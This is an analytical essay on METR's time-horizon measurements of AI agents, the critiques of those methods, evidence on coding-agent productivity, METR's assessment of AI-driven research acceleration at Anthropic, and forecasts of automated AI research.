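METR responded to the shortage of hard tasks on 20 November 2026 with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite adds tasks that METR thinks would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review.

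On tasks that a program can check, growth had not slowed. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. The latest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had reached tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the horizon has grown 600-fold from 4 minutes when Devin launched. That is 9.2 doublings in 32 months, or one every 3.5 months. The new result therefore fits the older series well, even though the tasks are different.

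Most of the human times in the new suite, however, are estimates, compared with 29% in the old one. Paying several experts to spend weeks on each task would be expensive, but the horizons of the newest models now depend mainly on educated guesses. If the experts guessed twice the true time for the longest tasks, and the times for short tasks were right, GPT-6 Astra's horizon would be 20 hours instead of 40, and the growth since March 2024 would be 8.2 doublings, or one every 3.9 months. An error of that size would greatly change the estimate of what Astra can do but would affect the trend fairly little.

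METR also tested work that calls for judgment, which a program cannot easily score. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful for their own work when they rated them. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In September, METR (2026) had included a similar exercise, using a dataset of conceptual arguments, among five difficult tasks for Claude Opus 5.5.

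Models show signs of improving at evaluation design. METR rated the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". None of the designs was useful to METR, so the bar is apparently lower than usefulness. Faisal notes that the judgment tasks are few, and METR has no doubling time for them. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

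One would expect a gap like this from reinforcement learning, which works best with automatic scoring. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success may take months to show and people may disagree about what success is. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist often skeptical of forecasts of rapid change, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

### Is human time a good scale of difficulty?

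METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced log₂(t), where t is human time, with a rising curve whose steepness could vary and was estimated from the data. To check that they were not just fitting noise, they repeatedly fitted the curve to about four fifths of the task groups and predicted the results on the rest. Their model predicted those results better than METR's kind of model on all 12 measures.

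The curve is close to a straight line over most of its range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are barely harder for AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Some corrected horizons for models in the flat region fall outside METR's 95% intervals.

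Models crossed the flat region in the year after Devin's launch, when horizons rose from about 4 minutes to 92 minutes for o3. Some of that year's growth was thus less impressive than it looked. The later rise to many hours happened where the line is nearly straight, so this criticism does not apply to it. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also scored each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how ability has grown, even where its estimates in minutes are wrong.

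The measure is more doubtful for longer tasks. The old suite ended at about 30 hours, and the line may not stay straight beyond that. A week-long task might be much harder than its length suggests, because early mistakes accumulate, or barely harder than a shorter task, because it consists of familiar steps. The November suite extends into this range, where most of the times are estimates, so it needs the same check.

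METR also treats each human time as exact, although it may come from only a few people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results without this assumption. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more:

- Including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.
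- Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%. METR averages only the successful attempts, and the people who fail would probably have needed longer.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

If METR's human times are all too short by the same factor, every model's horizon is too short by that factor, but the doubling time stays the same because the ratio between any two models' horizons doesn't change. Only an error that differs between short and long tasks can change the trend. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which the public data can't rule out. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too short, and the real growth would be faster than METR reports.

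In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in regularization, the part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme values. METR (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older ones less. A 20% error is about a third of a doubling, or a little over a month of progress at the current rate. Even a tenfold error would shift the date when models reach a given horizon by only 3.3 doublings, or about two years at the 2025 paper's rate and one year at the current rate.

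METR's data are good evidence that time horizons have grown quickly, but poor evidence about whether growth will speed up or slow down. Kwa and colleagues found that an exponential curve, which has a constant doubling time, fitted the AI models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a definite date. But *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds that four reasonable statistical models fit the January 2026 data about equally well but give very different forecasts. It also argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude.

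### Clean tasks and messy work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects instead that the tasks are too unlike real work for us to learn much about jobs from the horizons. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite test of success. Most jobs involve other people, unstated requirements and results that no program can score.

METR agrees with much of this. It rejects the idea that AI with an eight-hour horizon could automate jobs, and calls its tasks much "cleaner" than real work. It also compares its human times to those of a new employee or a freelancer with little knowledge of the project. A programmer who knows the code well might do a two-hour task considerably faster, so a two-hour horizon would cover less than two hours of that person's work.

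In the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues tried to measure the effect of messiness by rating every task on 16 features that they expected to be more common in real work and to affect how agents perform. Agents did worse on the messier tasks, but the trend over time was similar. METR later found that performance fell substantially when it judged the whole result rather than just whether the tests passed, and when maintainers reviewed patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. METR has since found similar exponential growth in other domains, from very different starting levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

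The critic in Transformer replied that these other domains are weak confirmation, because their benchmarks share the same flaws. Many of the human times are guesses, the tasks are also unrealistic, and AI companies train models aggressively to do well on them. The critic is right to question how independent this evidence is. If companies concentrate on tasks that a program can score, scores will rise quickly on all such benchmarks, whether or not models improve at other work.

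The objection is strongest when a horizon is treated as a measure of how much of someone's job a model can do. A 40-hour horizon does not mean that GPT-6 Astra can do an employee's work in half of all weeks, and METR doesn't claim that it does. The objection is weaker against the trend, since messier tasks showed similar growth, but even those tasks were scored automatically. For work that isn't scored automatically, METR has only a few judgment tasks and about a year of ratings.

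## Does progress in coding mean that AI research will soon be automated?

One of Devin's launch demonstrations showed it setting up the training of a language model, a routine job in AI research. The argument that coding agents will automate research starts from jobs like this. Much of the work is code and experiments, so agents that can do longer coding tasks speed up research. Faster research produces better models sooner, which in turn improves the agents. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic calls the end point recursive self-improvement, where an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic writes that this hasn't happened and isn't inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

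The argument has three weaknesses, and the first is that research also requires judgment. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how its researchers use coding agents, divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running experiments, analyzing them and communicating the findings. Use of agents grew in every category between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the text the agents produced. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. If coding takes 60% of a researcher's time and agents make it eight times faster, the whole job becomes only 2.1 times faster. Even instant coding would make the job only 2.5 times faster.

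The second is computing power. If an experiment occupies thousands of chips for a week, writing its code in an hour instead of a day saves little time. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot, so agents don't account for the whole increase.

The third is work that no program can check, such as METR's judgment tasks, on which models still did badly in November. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They take the possibility of automated AI research seriously but do not assume that it would lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

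### Do coding agents make people faster?

From February to June 2025, METR tested how AI affected the speed of experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task, and they took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already scoring 70% on SWE-bench Verified at the time, so high benchmark scores did not guarantee faster work, at least for people who knew their code well.

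METR began a larger trial in August 2025 but does not trust its results. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) explains that many more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The people who benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would underestimate the speedup. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. The 2025 slowdown is therefore weak evidence about today's tools, though it is still good evidence about those of early 2025.

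Surveys avoid these problems but depend on people's guesses. In a survey by METR (2026), the median estimates of how much AI tools had increased the value of people's work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, and the median estimate for speed was 3 times. Respondents estimated a 1.3-fold increase in value for March 2025, in the middle of the period when the trial measured a slowdown. The people and projects were different, but the contrast is a reason to discount self-reports.

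Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers produced eight times as much code as they had before 2025, though it called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied standard economic models to this increase. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, all the models he tried imply that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' total output. Some of his colleagues disagree. The assumption about quality is doubtful, because in a METR review, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the benchmark.

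### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Faster coding matters here only if it makes models improve faster. METR looked for this effect at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on headcount, AI use, training compute (the amount of calculation spent on training) and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

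METR's central estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

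The estimate of 1.9 depends on how METR did the analysis. Other choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case 1.9 is probably too high, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The shape of the increase is also disputed. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that it also fits a sudden jump with the arrival of Claude Mythos Preview, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A jump could come from a single unusually good model, whereas a steeper slope suggests that research itself has sped up. In dprkay's view, research sped up by about 1.5 times for much of 2026 and by 2 times only recently. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues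 that a single jump could explain the scores of the public models alone, but that the scores of Anthropic's internal models rule this out. Both find a real acceleration and differ mainly on its size and timing.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. Hiring may be one such factor. According to dprkay, two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned it, and one called it the biggest factor. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers saw "signs of life". So far, then, AI seems to contribute mainly by helping people with their research.

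Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR took no payment for the work and disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR worked only from records and interviews. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

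Brinsa also compares what Anthropic told the public in August with what it told METR. In the public version of its risk report, Anthropic put the speedup at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

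### From a doubled pace to tenfold faster labor

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress would be a much bigger change than it sounds, because AI would have to make researchers far more than twice as fast. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Cotra first separates software from hardware. Models improve because companies use more training compute and because researchers find algorithms that get more out of the same compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to provide all of the acceleration. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, doubling the total from two units to four would require three from algorithms, triple their earlier contribution. If algorithms had provided two thirds of the earlier progress, they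 would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, partly because AI may not have caused the whole acceleration.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes the rate of discovery follows a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula that here multiplies labor raised to one power by experiment compute raised to another. She treats the two as similarly important, so both powers are about one half. If experiment compute follows its previous trend, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times.

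The last step is that good ideas get harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner, so researchers need an ever larger speedup to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months they would need a speedup of "maybe" tenfold, which she compares to every researcher having ten days for each day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because ten people working together don't get ten times as much done as one.

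The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions. The table applies Cotra's first two steps to different inputs and leaves out the third.

| Overall pace | Algorithms' share of earlier progress | Power of labor in the formula | Labor speedup needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | one half | 0.5 | 9 times |
| 2 times | two thirds | 0.5 | 6.3 times |
| 2 times | two thirds | 0.7 | 3.7 times |
| 2 times | two thirds | 0.3 | 21 times |
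| 1.4 times | two thirds | 0.5 | 2.6 times |

The last row uses METR's estimate with all developers' models included, which brings the required speedup close to what people reported in METR's survey. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff now informally report a speedup of about 12 times, which fits her estimate "surprisingly well". But these reports have the same weakness as other self-reports, and they are the only direct support for a speedup as high as ten times.

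A skeptic can also reason backwards that if researchers are clearly not working ten times faster, either progress hasn't doubled or AI isn't the main reason. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* used the same concept of labor speedup, in which AI is as useful as having employees do everything faster, including meetings and thinking. It considered even a fourfold speedup at Anthropic very unlikely, but said that a speedup that large would be a reason to expect advanced AI much sooner. METR's assessment has since made such a speedup more believable. But Cotra's tenfold figure assumes that progress doubled mainly because of AI, so it isn't separate evidence that this happened.

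She also argues that the process could compound, with better models speeding up research further so that each generation arrives sooner than the last. A naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but this requires the speedup to grow faster than good ideas become scarce and compute becomes limiting. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. According to Mowshowitz, however, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't assess that finding.

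### What agents do inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI followed its September report with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) on 18 November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs a model after training. So agents were much better at monitoring training runs than at some of the engineering that research depends on.

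*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses this data and similar figures from Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart badly overestimate what agents can do in real research. Naam estimates from benchmark scores that the best model on 1 September should have had an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours. The horizon OpenAI found on its own tasks was 133 times shorter, at 12 minutes, and the one Google found was 177 times shorter, at 9 minutes.

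Much of this gap comes from comparing the best available model with the ones that the two companies had measured. When Naam compares the same models, which is fairer, the ratios fall to 33 and 41, but these are still very large. Measuring the horizons at an 80% success rate also makes them look short. A curve like METR's, drawn through OpenAI's 12 minutes at 80% and its 46% success on two-to-four-hour tasks, gives a 50% horizon of about two hours. This rough estimate is still about 20 times shorter than the working week METR found for GPT-6 Astra.

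Naam's article lists three objections from critics: his benchmark index may be the wrong one, Anthropic may be far ahead, and some of the tasks may have been impossible. The last could explain part of the gap, because researchers' requests, unlike METR's clean tasks, are sometimes vague or impossible. But an agent that replaces researchers would have to handle such requests too.

Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Four months is a short period, and OpenAI reported in September that researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work. If tasks of the same length also became harder, success rates would understate how much the agents had improved.

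These short horizons are compatible with METR's estimate that research at Anthropic has sped up. A researcher can start several agents, discard the failures and correct the rest, and still save time. People worked this way in OpenAI's September data, where over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The short horizons are a more serious problem for predictions that AI will soon do research without people. Naam rightly complains that Anthropic has not published comparable data. Without it, nobody outside the company can tell whether its agents are more reliable or its researchers are good at using unreliable ones.

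### How have the forecasts done?

The best-known forecast is AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027, and superintelligence follows within months. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best models had reached only about 75% by then. This miss is less informative than it looks, because the benchmark has so many faulty tasks that 85% may be above the highest score a model can legitimately reach.

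In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked all of the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025, including this one. They found that progress had been about 65% as fast as they had predicted, an unfavorable result even though they were grading their own work. At that pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. In July 2026, they raised the 65% figure to about 75%.

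Cotra's forecasts for 2026 erred in the other direction. In January, her median for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. In March, after METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, she called her forecast far too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. METR's November estimate of about 40 hours, a working week, is well above her January median but well below her March guess. At the current rate of growth, going from 40 to 100 hours would take nearly five months, so her correction was probably too large.

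In March Cotra also suggested that horizons might stop mattering at some point. People normally divide a project that takes months into pieces that take days or weeks. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could manage others by assigning them pieces, and together they could make steady progress on projects of any size. She doubts that this would fully work, because dividing up a project well takes an understanding of the whole. If it did work, agents could take on long research projects before any single agent had a horizon of months.

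The AI Futures Project's dates have shifted considerably. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo, so he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought this required from three years to one. This was largely a judgment call, which shows how loosely a horizon determines a date. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said it was unclear what horizon would correspond to full coding automation, or whether any finite one would. The project now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

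METR's assessment of Anthropic then brought the dates forward again. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if METR is right, AI is speeding up progress about 1.7 times, which puts it five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive before 2029, meaning that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human ones without AI. In November, all the forecasters in the group expected it to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows these questions closely, had also expected less, a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

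So the November forecast depends heavily on a single assessment of one company, with most of the key evidence redacted. OpenAI's date, March 2028, is somewhat later. It wrote in September that it already had an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction, and was making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by that date. This is OpenAI's goal for its own product, and it expects the researcher to work under human supervision.

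A panel polled by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026 gave much later dates. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert expected AI to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, expected this by 2047. This milestone is far broader than automating AI research, and the panel answered before METR's assessment. AI could automate research at a few companies long before it could replace the best lawyers and managers. But the AI Futures Project expects automated research to lead quickly to AI that can do almost everything, which would put the two milestones close together. The gap of about 20 years therefore reflects a real disagreement, both about when research will be automated and about how much would follow from it.
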